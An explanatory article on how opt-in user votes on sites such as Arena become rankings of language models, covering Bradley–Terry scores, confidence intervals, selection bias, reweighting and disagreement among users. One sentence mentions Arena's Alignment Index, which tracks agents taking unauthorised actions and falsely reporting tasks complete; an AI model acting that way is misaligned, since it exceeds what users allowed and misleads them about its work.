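# When unrepresentative user feedback still yields valid rankings of AI models

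## How user votes become a ranking of AI models

People who build or choose AI chatbots often want to know which of several large language models, the programs that write chatbots' answers, users would prefer. A cheap way to find out is to have a website or an app show users answers, collect their votes or ratings, and rank the models. These users are a convenience sample, meaning that they turned up or volunteered rather than being drawn at random. Readers of the ranking usually have a larger group in mind, which statisticians call the target population. For AI models, this population has to include people's tasks as well as the people, because a model that writes good code may write poor condolence letters.

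The best-known ranking of this kind comes from Arena, a free website that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena. They later renamed it LMArena, and it became Arena in 2026.

### One vote

Each vote starts with a prompt that the visitor writes. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), a paper by the site's founders and their colleagues, explains that they offered no ready-made prompts because they wanted varied requests from real use. The site sends the prompt to two models and shows their answers side by side, without names. The visitor can keep chatting with both before pressing one of four buttons: left is better, right is better, "tie", or "both are bad". The models' names appear only after the vote. The site draws a new pair for the next prompt, according to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* (2026).

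The models are anonymous to stop people from voting for a brand. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes do not count if they are cast after the names are visible or in a separate mode where visitors pick the two models themselves. In the early data, Chiang and colleagues also discarded conversations that contained the name of a model or its maker. Some of the anonymous models are unreleased variants that developers run under codenames, a practice known as private testing.

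Two of the four buttons, "tie" and "both are bad", pick no winner. A forum thread titled *Human level representation?* reproduces the site's early scoring code, which counted either vote as half a win for each model. Two excellent answers rated a tie therefore had the same effect on the ranking as two useless ones rated bad.

### From votes to scores

Each vote concerns one pair of models and one prompt. To get from there to a single list, Arena fits the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that Ernst Zermelo introduced in 1929 and that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalised in 1952. It gives every AI model one number, its score. If model A has score a and model B has score b, then

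P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

Arena's software looks for the scores that would make the recorded votes most probable. The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 100 to every score would change no prediction. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the method, discusses this property. A score therefore measures only how a model compares with the others on the list, not how good it is on its own.

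The Bradley–Terry formula also simplifies voters' preferences. A board with 427 models has 90,951 possible pairs, each with its own win rate (the share of votes that one model wins against the other), and the formula has to reproduce all of them from 426 score differences. As Fang and colleagues note, no set of scores can fit a cycle in which A usually beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

For display, Arena stretches the scores to the scale that chess players know from Elo ratings, on which a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. The formula becomes

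P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((b − a) / 400))

IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary from a Chinese technology news site, records the leaderboards for August 31 to September 6, 2026. Claude Fable 5 led the text leaderboard with 1507 points, and a version of Claude Opus 4.6 was second with 1505. A 2-point gap gives the leader an expected win rate of 1 / (1 + 10^(−2/400)), or 50.3%, in votes between the two. The tenth model had 1492 points, and the leader's expected win rate against it was still only about 52%.

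The margin is the distance of a win rate from 50%, and it varies widely between comparisons. Scores on the front-end board, where visitors judge web pages the models built, were far more spread out that same week. Scores on the text board are also more spread out when the comparison includes lower-ranked models. On November 22, 2026, the text board's leader, Gemini 4 Carbon, scored 1527, while Granite 4.1 8B, a small model from IBM, scored 1305 (Arena, 2026).

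| Comparison | Scores | Gap | Expected win rate of the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text, September: first and second | 1507, 1505 | 2 | 50.3% |
| Text, September: first and tenth | 1507, 1492 | 15 | 52.2% |
| Front end, September: first and second | 1797, 1762 | 35 | 55.0% |
| Front end, September: first and tenth | 1797, 1625 | 172 | 72.9% |
| Text, November: first and Granite 4.1 8B | 1527, 1305 | 222 | 78.2% |

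The top models on the text board used to be further apart. In the data that Chiang and colleagues published for January 2024, GPT-4 Turbo won 68% of its votes against an older version of GPT-4, and at least that share against each of the ten other models in the table.

The top models' scores are close together partly because Arena counts ties. In November 2026 the leading text model had 4,273 votes on Arena's standard board and 3,309 on the version without ties, so nearly a quarter of its votes were ties. Leaving ties out widened the gap between first and tenth place from 29 points to 36.

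### What the printed interval covers

Each score has a plus-or-minus figure showing its 95% confidence interval, which LMArena computes with software it has released for anyone to check. In the September table, Claude Fable 5 scored 1507 ±5 from 27,189 votes. Claude Fable 5.1, which had just been added and ranked third, scored 1504 ±11 from 2,906 votes.

If the site collected its votes again from the same stream of visitors with the same habits, the scores would come out slightly different, because different people would happen to arrive and draw different pairs of models. A 95% confidence interval is wide enough to contain the long-run score in about 95 of 100 such repetitions, and it narrows as votes come in.

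Arena uses the intervals to calculate a range of ranks for each model. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above its own. Its worst possible rank also counts the models whose intervals overlap with its own. In the September table, five of the other nine models in the top ten had intervals that overlapped with the leader's, so the leader's true rank could have been as low as sixth.

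The interval covers only chance error. The imagined repetitions all draw on the same visitors, so if those visitors differ from the target population, every repetition contains the same error, called bias, and the interval doesn't include it. More votes from the same pool of visitors would narrow the interval without reducing the bias. Near an even contest, one percentage point of win rate equals about seven points on Arena's scale. If Arena's voters favoured one of the two leading models by one percentage point more than the target population does, the error in the gap between them would be more than three times the published gap.

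In its leaderboard policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), Arena promises that scores stay "unbiased" however the site sets each model's chance of being drawn for a battle. New and leading models appear in more battles than others, and the software reweights the votes so that this does not distort the scores. The promise covers the selection of models but not of the users who judge them.

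### Who comes, what they ask and who votes

A selection effect is a distortion that arises because the people who vote differ systematically from those who don't. On a site like Arena, it can occur in at least three places, which seem worth distinguishing because fixing it in one may not fix it in another.

Arena's voters are people who chose to spend time on a website for comparing AI models. Arena describes them as AI enthusiasts, students, researchers, developers and "everyday users", but doesn't give the share of each group. One of the few things on record is the language they use. In January 2024, Chiang and colleagues counted 77% of conversations in English and 5% in Chinese, and no other language reached 2%. By then, about 90,000 people had cast some 240,000 votes, fewer than three each on average. People can vote as often as they like, so frequent voters have more influence on the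 ranking.

The prompts can also be unrepresentative, even if the voters are a perfect cross-section of humanity. A nurse who visits Arena out of curiosity may test the models with a riddle and never ask the drug dosage question she would ask at work. Reweighting the votes by voters' age or country would not fix this.

Arena's operators can also deliberately change the mix of prompts, as they did in 2026. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that in March the site began turning 10% of its ordinary single-model chats into battles between two models, and that on May 12 it began counting the resulting votes. These battles start in the middle of a conversation, and their prompts are longer, harder and more often about programming. Arena found two new biases in the votes. People favoured the answer on the left, and models did better when the earlier part of the conversation came from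 a model made by the same company. Arena added a term for each bias to the Bradley–Terry fit and told users to expect slight shifts in the scores, which would occur even if the models and users' preferences stayed the same.

Finally, users choose whether to vote. Nobody pays them, and LMArena tells them there is no pressure to vote if they are unsure. The company considers this a strength because it leaves only votes that come from real interest. Voters may well take more care as a result, but they are also people with an opinion strong enough to click. When LMArena launched its commercial service, it reported more than 3 million monthly users and more than 2 million monthly votes, which could be less than one vote per user. When a battle grows out of an ordinary chat and the user skips the vote, Arena discards it. If people who find long answers tiresome tend to leave without voting, models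 that write long answers will look more popular than they are.

### Arena in 2026

By November 22, 2026, the text board was based on 9,241,799 votes, nearly forty times the total in January 2024. Arena says its platform draws tens of millions of visitors a month, according to IT之家's report on its latest funding, *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026).

Arena began as a research project and is now a business whose customers include companies it ranks. Its founders incorporated it in April 2025, according to The Next Web (2026), and that September it began selling evaluations based on its users' feedback to model developers and other firms. IT之家 gives its annualised revenue as $30 million in January 2026 and, by Arena's own disclosure, $100 million in June. *AI Evaluation Startup LMArena Valued at $1.7 Billion in New Funding Round* (Roof and Drew) reported that investors put in $150 million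 at that valuation, and on October 8, 2026 Arena announced another $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion. TechCrunch titled its article on the company *The leaderboard "you can't game," funded by the companies it ranks*. Arena has committed to evaluating every model by the same method, whatever the commercial interest, but even then its voters would still be whoever happened to visit the site.

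The company has also started to rank models on more than votes. In June 2026 it opened a board for agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as a web browser or a command line. This board ranks agents by whether users download the finished file, object, or ask for another attempt. In October Arena added an Alignment Index, which tracks failures such as unauthorised actions and false reports that a task is complete.

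Behavioural traces avoid part of the voting button's problem, since a download leaves a record whether or not the user chooses to give an opinion. But the visitors and their tasks remain just as self-selected, and the traces can introduce selection effects of their own. One of Arena's first agent scores measured how quickly a model recovered from a command-line error. It covered only sessions with an error, so a model that made none earned no credit. On October 12, Arena replaced it with a score that counts errors per command, and many models changed rank.

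### Ratings inside products

Developers also collect feedback in their own apps. Chat products commonly put thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer, and may show a small survey at the end of a conversation. These ratings are opt-in, and only some users give them. The rater sees one answer instead of two, usually knows which company's product it is, and judges the answer by their own standard. To rank two models, the developer compares the share of approving ratings each received.

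The share of positive ratings is an estimate of users' level of satisfaction, and it is unreliable when the raters are volunteers. Suppose 80% of model A's ratings and 70% of model B's are positive, but the figures would be 65% and 55% if every user had answered. Both shares are 15 percentage points too high. A company that told its investors that 80% of users were satisfied with A would be misleading them, but it would still be right to ship A rather than B, because the error is the same for both models.

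The second company needs a valid ranking, meaning the order that the target population would give if all its members judged the models on their own tasks. A ranking can be valid even if every percentage is wrong, but fairly small errors can make it invalid if they are larger for some models than for others. If the raters had overstated satisfaction with A by 5 points and with B by 20, they would have put B first, with 75% to A's 70%.

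Pairwise votes can also give the right ranking even when the numbers are off. They record which of two models a user prefers, not how highly the user rates each one, so the number that can be wrong is the win rate. If A wins 60% of the votes against B on a website but would win 54% in the target population, the website's votes overstate A's lead, but the ranking of A above B is still correct.

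## When a skewed sample still orders two models correctly

Suppose a company wants to know which of two models, A and B, people prefer. Let Y be 1 for a person who prefers A and 0 for a person who prefers B, ignoring ties. The average of Y over the target population is A's true win rate. Each member of this population is a person with a task, shortened here to "person".

Each person also has some chance of voting, π. Someone with twice another person's chance will turn up among the votes twice as often, so A's win rate among voters is a weighted average with π as the weight. If E stands for an average over the target population, this win rate comes to about E[πY] / E[π]. Subtracting the true win rate, E[Y], gives the bias:

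bias = E[πY] / E[π] − E[Y] = Cov(π, Y) / E[π]

Cov(π, Y) is the covariance of voting and preference. It is positive if people who prefer A are more likely to vote than people who prefer B, negative if they are less likely, and zero if there is no difference. Bethlehem applied the formula to online surveys that anyone can fill in, and concluded that they were unfit for official statistics (*Can We Make Official Statistics with Self-Selection Web Surveys?*, 2009).

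A skewed sample ranks two models in the wrong order only if its bias favours the model that the population likes less and is larger than the other model's true lead.

A voting site can get the win rate right even if its voters differ from the population in age, country or profession. Every voter could be a programmer from California, as long as Californian programmers split between A and B the way everyone else does. It also matters little if people vote mainly when they are annoyed, provided that annoyed people split the same way as contented ones. The win rate becomes biased when the choice to vote is related to which model the person prefers.

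Bethlehem's example of this is a Dutch literary prize that the public awarded in 2005 through an open vote on a website. More than 90,000 people voted, and 72% of them chose a new Bible translation that wasn't among the nominated books. Bible societies, a Christian broadcaster and a Christian newspaper had campaigned for it, which the rules allowed. Many voters presumably came to the site to vote for a particular book, so their probability of taking part (π) depended on their choice (Y) about as directly as it can.

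### How lopsided voting has to be

With only two possible preferences, the bias is easier to picture as a ratio. Suppose 54% of the population prefers A. If A's supporters vote at rate a and B's supporters at rate b, the votes will split 54a to 46b. In general,

odds among voters = true odds × (a / b)

A's true odds here are 54 to 46, or 1.17. B comes out ahead only if B's supporters are at least 17% more likely to vote than A's.

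Arena's scores also express odds, so the same calculation works for any gap on its scale. When the true gap is two points, which was the published gap between first and second place on the text board in September 2026, the order reverses if the runner-up's supporters are 1.2% more likely to vote. For a gap of 100 points they would have to be 78% more likely, and for the 222 points between that board's leader and a small IBM model in November, about 3.6 times as likely. A 1.2% difference in voting habits is plausible on almost any website, but a factor of 3.6 would probably require an organised campaign.

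### Two pairs with the same 57%

In the next example, AI enthusiasts make up 20% of the population but cast 80% of the votes, so they are 16 times as likely to vote as everyone else. The site compares two pairs of models, and in each pair A wins 57% of the votes.

| | Pair one | Pair two |
|---|---|---|
| Enthusiasts who prefer A | 58% | 60% |
| Other people who prefer A | 53% | 45% |
| A's win rate among voters | 57% | 57% |
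| A's win rate in the population | 54% | 48% |
| Bias | +3 points | +9 points |

The voters are equally unrepresentative in both comparisons, but the bias is three times as large in pair two. With two groups, the covariance formula reduces to

bias = (enthusiasts' share of votes − their share of the population) × (difference between the groups' win rates)

The first factor is 80% − 20%, or 0.6, for both pairs. The groups differ by 5 points over pair one and by 15 points over pair two, so the bias is 3 points for pair one and 9 points for pair two. Someone who sees only the votes sees A ahead by 7 points in both pairs. That lead is larger than the bias for pair one, so the site ranks those models correctly even though it overstates A's lead. The bias for pair two is larger than the lead, and the population prefers B.

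The same unrepresentative sample of visitors can therefore order one pair of models correctly and another pair wrongly, and the leaderboard does not show which pair is in the right order.

Whether the order is right also depends on which users the ranking is for. In pair two, if a share s of the population are enthusiasts, A's win rate is 45% + 15% × s, which is above 50% when s is above one third. The votes would give the right order for a company that sells to software developers, if half of them are enthusiasts, but the wrong order for a company that sells to the general public.

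### When every group prefers the same model

In pair one, enthusiasts and other people both prefer A. Any mixture of 58% and 53% lies between the two, so A wins in every population made up of these groups, whatever their shares. This is useful for a leaderboard because nobody knows what share of the world's chatbot users are enthusiasts. A's margin above 50% would still be uncertain, but only between 3 and 8 points.

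The guarantee covers only the groups that someone has checked. If retired people never visit the site, agreement between students and programmers doesn't show which model retired people would prefer.

Model A can also win in every age group and on every task in the sample, yet lose in the target population. Suppose A wins 70% of votes from young people who are coding and from older people who are writing, but only 40% from young people who are writing and older people who are coding. Suppose also that the first two groups cast 35% of the votes each, and the other two 15% each. A then wins 61% of the vote in both age groups and on both tasks. But in a population where 80% of users are young people writing or older people coding, A wins only 46%. To catch this, the analyst would have to check each combination of age and task.

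Finally, the group percentages come only from people who voted. If other people in general are less likely to prefer A than the few of them who came to the site, the 53% is biased. In pair one, A would lose its majority in the population if the true figure for other people were below 48%. The two groups would then disagree, but the disagreement would not be visible in the votes.

### Reweighting the groups

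When groups disagree, as in pair two, the analyst can still recover the right order by counting each group according to its share of the population. Statisticians call this post-stratification. The analyst divides the population into cells, estimates A's win rate within each cell from the votes, and averages the results:

estimated win rate = Σ (population of cell × win rate in cell) / total population

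For pair two, this gives 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 45% = 48%, the correct figure, from the very votes that showed 57%.

Post-stratification requires knowing which cell each voter belongs to and how large each cell is in the target population, which a voting site may not have the data to determine. It also assumes that voters resemble non-voters within each cell. Wang, Rothschild and colleagues used the method on an opt-in poll of Xbox players in *Forecasting Elections with Non-Representative Polls*. They treat the respondents in each cell as a random sample of the people in that cell, and note that this is reasonable only if the cells are fine enough. "Other people" is a very coarse cell, and a retired teacher who visits a chatbot arena is probably not a typical retired teacher.

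The drawback of finer cells is that fewer people fall into each. Wang and colleagues combined sex, race, age, education, state, party, ideology and past vote into 176,256 cells. They had 345,858 respondents, an average of about two people per cell, so many cells must have been empty. They therefore used multilevel regression, which estimates a sparse cell partly from similar cells with more data.

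Regression can't safely fill a gap if nobody in the sample is similar to the people who are missing. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues, 2026) makes this explicit for rankings of language models in one of its assumptions, positivity, which is that every kind of prompt has some chance of receiving a vote for every pair of models. This assumption fails if nurses never bring their dosage questions to the site.

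Reweighting also makes the estimate noisier. In the example, each vote from a non-enthusiast counts 16 times as much as a vote from an enthusiast. Leslie Kish's standard formula for the effect of uneven weights implies that 10,000 votes weighted this way are about as precise as 3,100 unweighted ones. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) points out that this formula doesn't account for any selection bias that remains after weighting.

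Reweighting by topic can leave most of the bias in place. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) tested it on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*. They took a public set of model answers graded by GPT-4, counted 62.5% of them as satisfactory, and simulated users who rated only some of them. When the chance of a rating depended only on the topic, reweighting brought the estimate to within one percentage point of the truth. They then made dissatisfied users up to ten times as likely to leave a rating as satisfied users with the same topic. The raw ratings now gave an estimate of 26%, and reweighting by topic raised it only to 36%. Because the users were simulated, the experiment isn't evidence of how real users behave, but it shows how reweighting fails when users who rate answers differ from those who don't within the same topic.

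Even an error this large can leave two models in the right order if it affects both alike. Suppose users are satisfied with 80% of A's answers and 70% of B's, and dissatisfied users are 2.5 times as likely to leave a rating, whichever model they used. This divides the odds that a rating is a thumbs-up by 2.5 for both models. A's share of thumbs-up ratings falls to 62% and B's to 48%. Both figures are far too low, but A still ranks above B. The order would be right at any other ratio too, as long as it was the same for both models.

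If the ratios differ, the order can flip. For example, the company might send its coding requests to A, and people whose code fails might be especially likely to complain. If dissatisfied users of A are five times as likely to rate as satisfied ones, A's share drops to 44% and B appears better. In *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data*, Yang, Dempsey and colleagues (2023) found a similar cancellation in a real survey, which measured weekly changes in vaccination much better than it measured the level of vaccination.

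### What a million votes are worth

The bias formula uses each person's chance of voting, so it describes what happens on average. Xiao-Li Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, replaced the chance with the fact. Let R be 1 for each person who did vote and 0 for each person who didn't, and let f be the share of the population that voted. The error in the win rate is then exactly Cov(R, Y) / f. A covariance is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of R is √(f(1 − f)), so

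error = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

Here ρ is the correlation between voting and preferring A, which Meng calls the data defect correlation. The last term, σ, is the standard deviation of Y, which is close to 0.5 whenever preferences are split almost evenly. The identity holds for any sample, random or not, because it is algebraic.

If a site has a million voters from a population of a billion, then f = 0.001. With ρ = 0.005, the error is 0.005 × 31.6 × 0.5 = 0.079, or 7.9 percentage points. If the population were evenly split, A would win 57.9% of the site's votes, with a reported margin of error of 0.1 points.

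A random sample can also be wrong by 7.9 points, but only if it is tiny. Meng defines the effective sample size as the number of randomly chosen people who would give the same mean squared error, and derives the approximation

n_eff ≈ f / (1 − f) × 1 / ρ²

This comes to 0.001 × 40,000, or about 40. The million volunteers give as accurate a win rate as 40 people drawn at random.

Meng estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between intending to vote for Donald Trump and answering a large election survey in 2016. In *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*, Chooi (2026) repeated the calculation for 2024 and found −0.0030 among confirmed voters. In Texas, the survey's 4,222 respondents gave an estimate of Trump's share no more accurate than 19 random respondents would have given, and in Wyoming its 88 respondents were equivalent to 17 random ones. The correlation for a leaderboard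 could be larger, because voting sites don't try to match their users to the adult population as these surveys did, or smaller, because few people feel as strongly about a chatbot as they do about Trump.

A correlation of 0.005 is also larger than it seems. When only one person in a thousand votes and preferences are evenly split, the correlation can't exceed 0.032 even if every voter prefers A. In the example, about 11.6 of every 10,000 people who prefer A vote, compared with 8.4 of every 10,000 who prefer B, so A's supporters are 38% more likely to vote. Meng anticipates this objection and replies that even a tenth of the bias he assumed for the 2016 polls would have cut the effective sample size by 98%.

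With f = 0.001, a correlation of 0.00018 in the runner-up's favour would cancel a two-point lead on Arena's scale. That is less than a twenty-fifth of the 0.005 correlation in the example. It would take about 116,000 random votes between the two models to distinguish this lead from a tie with 95% confidence, and the site has the equivalent of 40. But if a model had a true win rate of 78%, the same correlation of 0.005 working against it would lower its win rate to 72%, and it would easily keep its place.

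A small effective sample size can still be enough to show which of two models is better. Forty random votes give an imprecise estimate of a win rate, but they are plenty to establish that people prefer a frontier model to a small one from several years earlier. A leaderboard can therefore be quite reliable about models that are far apart, even when its ordering of the top two is nearly worthless.

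### Careless votes and one-sided votes

All of this assumes that people vote for the model they prefer. Meng's identity also depends on this assumption, as *Big data, big problems* (2021) stresses in a reply to researchers who had applied the identity to vaccine surveys. When recorded answers can be wrong, ρ no longer measures only who took part. Votes on a voting site can be wrong because people skim, press the wrong button or get bored.

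Suppose that 60% of voters prefer A, but that 30% of all votes are coin flips. A wins 60% of the careful votes and half of the others, or 57% in total. If e is the share of coin flips,

recorded margin = (1 − e) × true margin

The margin shrinks from 10 points to 7. It can't drop below zero however many people flip coins, so B can overtake A only by chance in a small sample. The same holds if people sometimes press the wrong button, as long as they do so less than half the time and equally often whichever model they prefer.

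Now suppose that careless voters always choose B, perhaps because its answers are longer, instead of flipping a coin. A's recorded win rate becomes (1 − e) × 60%, which falls below 50% once more than one vote in six is careless. If A's true win rate is 54%, this happens once careless votes exceed 7.4% of the total. If the two models are two points apart on Arena's scale, it happens at less than 0.6%.

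Whether a voting habit favours one model can depend on how the site works. Arena's voters tend to prefer the left-hand answer. This only shrinks the margin between two models if the site puts each on the left half of the time, but it would favour a model that appeared there more often than the other. A preference for long answers doesn't average out, because a model that writes at length does so on either side of the screen. That preference may not be an error, though, if people in the target population would also rather have the longer answer after using it for their own work.

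Coin-flip votes leave the order intact only if they are spread evenly among the voters. In pair two, the population prefers B by 52% to 48%. If the site's voters were perfectly representative and the enthusiasts read carefully, but 60% of the votes from other people were coin flips, A's recorded win rate among those other people would rise from 45% to 48%. Its total would become 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 48% = 50.4%, putting it ahead of B. The coin flips favour neither model, but they weaken the other group's recorded preference for B and so give the enthusiasts more influence over the result.

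### Why more votes don't help

More votes from the same kinds of people reduce only chance error. In the example with coin flips, the recorded win rate settles on 57% instead of 60%. The order is still correct, and more votes make it less likely that chance will reverse the smaller margin. With one-sided errors or selection bias, the recorded win rate may settle on the wrong side of 50%, and more votes then only make the wrong order look more certain. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox.

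The ratio of the voting rates determines the bias, so more votes don't reduce the error if A's supporters are still 38% more likely to vote than B's. In Meng's identity, the term √((1 − f) / f) shrinks as more people vote. If f rose from 0.001 to 0.01 and ρ stayed at 0.005, the error would fall from 7.9 points to 2.5. But if the ratio stays the same, ρ rises to about 0.016 and the error remains 7.9 points. The ratio has to shrink only when the site has reached a large part of the population, since nobody can be more than 100% likely to vote.

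Random sampling works because it breaks the link between voting and preference. In a random sample from a billion people, the correlation between the two, ρ, is typically around 0.00003, and it gets smaller as the population grows. *Are We There Yet?* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) explains that with volunteers, if each person's chance of answering depends on what their answer would be, the correlation is set by people's behaviour and doesn't vanish in a larger population.

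### Why the votes can't reveal the bias

A site cannot measure this bias from its own records and subtract it. Suppose it shows users 1,000 pairs of answers from A and B and receives 57 votes for A and 43 for B. In the other 900 cases, the user leaves without voting. One explanation is that 570 users preferred A, 430 preferred B, and one in ten of each group voted. Another is that 480 preferred A and 520 preferred B, but 11.9% of A's supporters voted and 8.3% of B's did. Both explanations fit the recorded votes, but A is the better model only under the first.

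The site has two numbers, the votes for each model, and three unknowns: the true win rate and the two voting rates. Morandi and Viswanathan make the same argument about thumbs ratings, where each topic gives two equations in three unknowns, so infinitely many combinations fit the data equally well. More data would make the two known numbers more precise but still wouldn't determine the three unknowns. Without assumptions about the 900 silent users, an analyst can say only that between 5.7% and 95.7% of users prefer A.

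Ranking methods therefore have to rely on an outside assumption. Frauen and colleagues assume that preferences are "missing at random", meaning that for a given prompt and pair of models, whether someone records a preference doesn't depend on what that preference is. They call this standard, and it may be reasonable when a company pays people to judge every pair it shows them. It is much harder to defend when users can leave without voting. *compar:IA* (2026), a paper about the French government's own arena for language models, acknowledges that self-selection, the mix of prompts and the kind of people who use the site all influence its votes. It advises readers to treat its leaderboard positions as indicative, not definitive.

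Evidence from outside the votes can replace some of the assumption. Morandi and Viswanathan gave their model rough figures for how often satisfied users leave a rating and how much more often dissatisfied ones do. In the simulation where the topic-weighted estimate was 36%, the new estimate was 55%, much closer to the true 62.5%. But its 95% interval ran from 38% to 72%, which is too wide to separate most pairs of competing models. Morandi and Viswanathan also suggest checking the result against a small set of interactions whose quality people have judged directly. This check would also help with a ranking if the site chose the interactions at random and had nearly all of them judged.

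Chooi filled in the missing number for the 2024 survey with the average correlation from the 2016 election. This correction reduced the typical error in Trump's share of a state's vote from 13 points to 5. He cautions that it probably worked because the bias was similar in both years. He could calculate the 2016 correlation only by comparing the earlier survey with the official vote count. Chatbot leaderboards have no equivalent count unless someone asks a representative sample of users which model they prefer.

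## What a single score means when users disagree

Suppose a site had removed all of this bias, and everyone in the target population had compared every pair of models on their own tasks. If there were only two models, the one with more than half the votes would rank first. But when people disagree about three or more models, their votes can produce win rates that no single ranking matches.

The Bradley–Terry formula gives every voter the same chance of preferring A to B, so it treats disagreement as noise around an order that everyone shares. If A wins 60% of the votes, that could mean everyone picks A six times out of ten, or that 60% of people always pick A and the rest always pick B. The scores are the same either way. Lasting disagreement between users, or between tasks, is usually called heterogeneity.

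*Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with six models, a to f. In one population, 60% of users rank the models from a to f and the other 40% rank them from f to a. In another, ten equally large groups each have a different ranking. In both populations, the model that comes earlier in the alphabet wins 60% of the votes in every pair, so a leaderboard would put a, b and c on top. Those three include every user's favourite in the second population, but in the first they are the models that 40% of users like least.

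### When disagreeing users still fit the formula

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, work out exactly which win rates the formula can reproduce. It must be possible to assign each model a positive number so that the odds in any pair equal the ratio of the two models' numbers. The odds of A beating C must then equal the odds of A beating B times the odds of B beating C. If both of those are 3 to 2, the odds of A beating C must be 9 to 4, a win rate of 69%.

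In both of Haghtalab and colleagues' populations, a beats c only 60% of the time, so the formula doesn't fit exactly. A fit that counts every pair equally still gives the correct order, a to f, and gets only the sizes of the gaps wrong.

Votes can also fit the formula perfectly when users disagree completely, so a good fit is no evidence that users agree. If half of the users rank the models from a to f and the other half from f to a, every win rate is 50%, and giving all six models equal scores reproduces those rates exactly.

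### When the order depends on which pairs the site shows

If no scores reproduce the win rates, the software still returns some. Pukdee and colleagues prove that, with enough votes, it returns the scores that minimise

Σ (share of votes on the pair) × D(true win rate, predicted win rate)

The sum runs over all pairs, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far a predicted probability is from the true one. The result is the closest approximation the formula allows, but a pair that the site shows ten times as often counts ten times as much.

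For example, suppose there are three equal groups of users. One ranks three models A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and the last ranks them C, A, B. Everyone votes in line with their own ranking 80% of the time. A then beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each with 60% of the votes, so the totals are circular even though no user's preferences are. The table shows the fitted scores on Arena's scale, with the average set to zero.

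| Where the votes are | Fitted order | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| 80% on A–B, 10% on each other pair | A, C, B | +29, 0, −29 |
| 80% on B–C, 10% on each other pair | B, A, C | +29, 0, −29 |
| 80% on C–A, 10% on each other pair | C, B, A | +29, 0, −29 |
| One third on each pair | three-way tie | 0, 0, 0 |

Users' preferences are the same in every row. When most votes compare A with B, the scores imply that A would win 54% of votes against C, but it actually wins 40%.

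Real sites sample unevenly. Chiang and colleagues designed a rule that favours the pairs where one more vote would reduce the uncertainty most, and Arena now also gives new and leading models extra battles. Because the formula might be wrong, Chiang and colleagues defined a model's score as the best fit when every pair counts equally. To estimate it, they divide each vote's weight by the probability that the site would draw that pair. In the cycle above, this gives a three-way tie however the votes are spread across the pairs. Arena promises "unbiased" scores, and this seems to be the sense in which they can be unbiased. Chiang and colleagues also chose confidence intervals that stay valid when the formula is wrong, but these are intervals for the best-fitting score, and a poor fit doesn't in itself make them wider.

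Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, warn that Arena's ranking is highly sensitive to which pairs of models it samples. The fit they analyse doesn't reweight the pairs, so the warning applies mainly to sites that don't reweight or that use the wrong weights.

If the site draws one pair of models a hundredth as often as another, reweighting counts each vote on the rarer pair a hundred times as much, which makes the scores noisy. Reweighting also can't make up for a pair with no votes, which can happen when a site retires one model before the other is released but keeps both on the leaderboard.

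The noise matters in practice. In October 2026, the leading model on Arena's mathematics board could have been anywhere from 1st to 29th, as Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*. Their method, PP-Rank, keeps the inverse weights and adds cheap ratings from a language model judge on a large stock of prompts that nobody has voted on. It uses the human votes to correct the judge's bias, and if the judge's ratings are useless, it shrinks their contribution towards zero. In experiments with synthetic data, PP-Rank cut the cost of an evaluation by up to 53% without losing precision.

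PP-Rank requires the site to know the probability it gave each pair at the time of the draw. The site also has to keep drawing every pair at random now and then, and Sargent and colleagues prove that it can't phase this out unless the judge is perfect. They also assume that prompts come from a fixed population, but Arena's population changed in May 2026, when it began counting battles that start in the middle of ordinary chats.

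The site can avoid the formula if users never truly disagree. Zhang and Chen (2025), in *Model-free Rank Aggregation in the Presence of Rater Heterogeneity*, choose the order that agrees with the most votes. Their method tolerates moderately uneven sampling and large differences in how consistent raters are. But it assumes that every rater is more likely than not to follow the same order on every pair, so it covers the case where disagreement is noise. In the cycle, where users truly disagree, the method would have to go against the majority on at least one pair, and would pick the pair with the fewest votes.

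### When the order depends on which models are listed

Giving every pair of models equal weight removes the effect of sampling but makes the ranking depend on which models are included. Gölz and colleagues note that the Bradley–Terry order then matches the Borda count, which ranks each model by its average win rate against the others.

Suppose 35% of users rank three models A, B, C, 20% rank them A, C, B, and 45% rank them B, C, A.

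| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| B | 45% | – | 80% | 62.5% |
| C | 45% | 20% | – | 32.5% |

B comes first, although 55% of users prefer A to both other models. If the site removed C, A would come first. It's not obvious which order is better, since 45% of users like A least, while 80% put B first or second. With more than two models, the target population's ranking isn't fully defined until someone chooses a rule for combining the votes.

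Adding a copy of a model can also change the winner. A proof in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) uses a population with three types of users, each of which follows the Bradley–Terry formula exactly. Among models a, b and c, a has the highest average win rate, with 54% to b's 50%. Adding an exact copy of c puts b ahead, with 55% to a's 51%, because b does well against c, which now counts twice in the averages. Leaderboards often list several versions of one model, and these may be close to copies.

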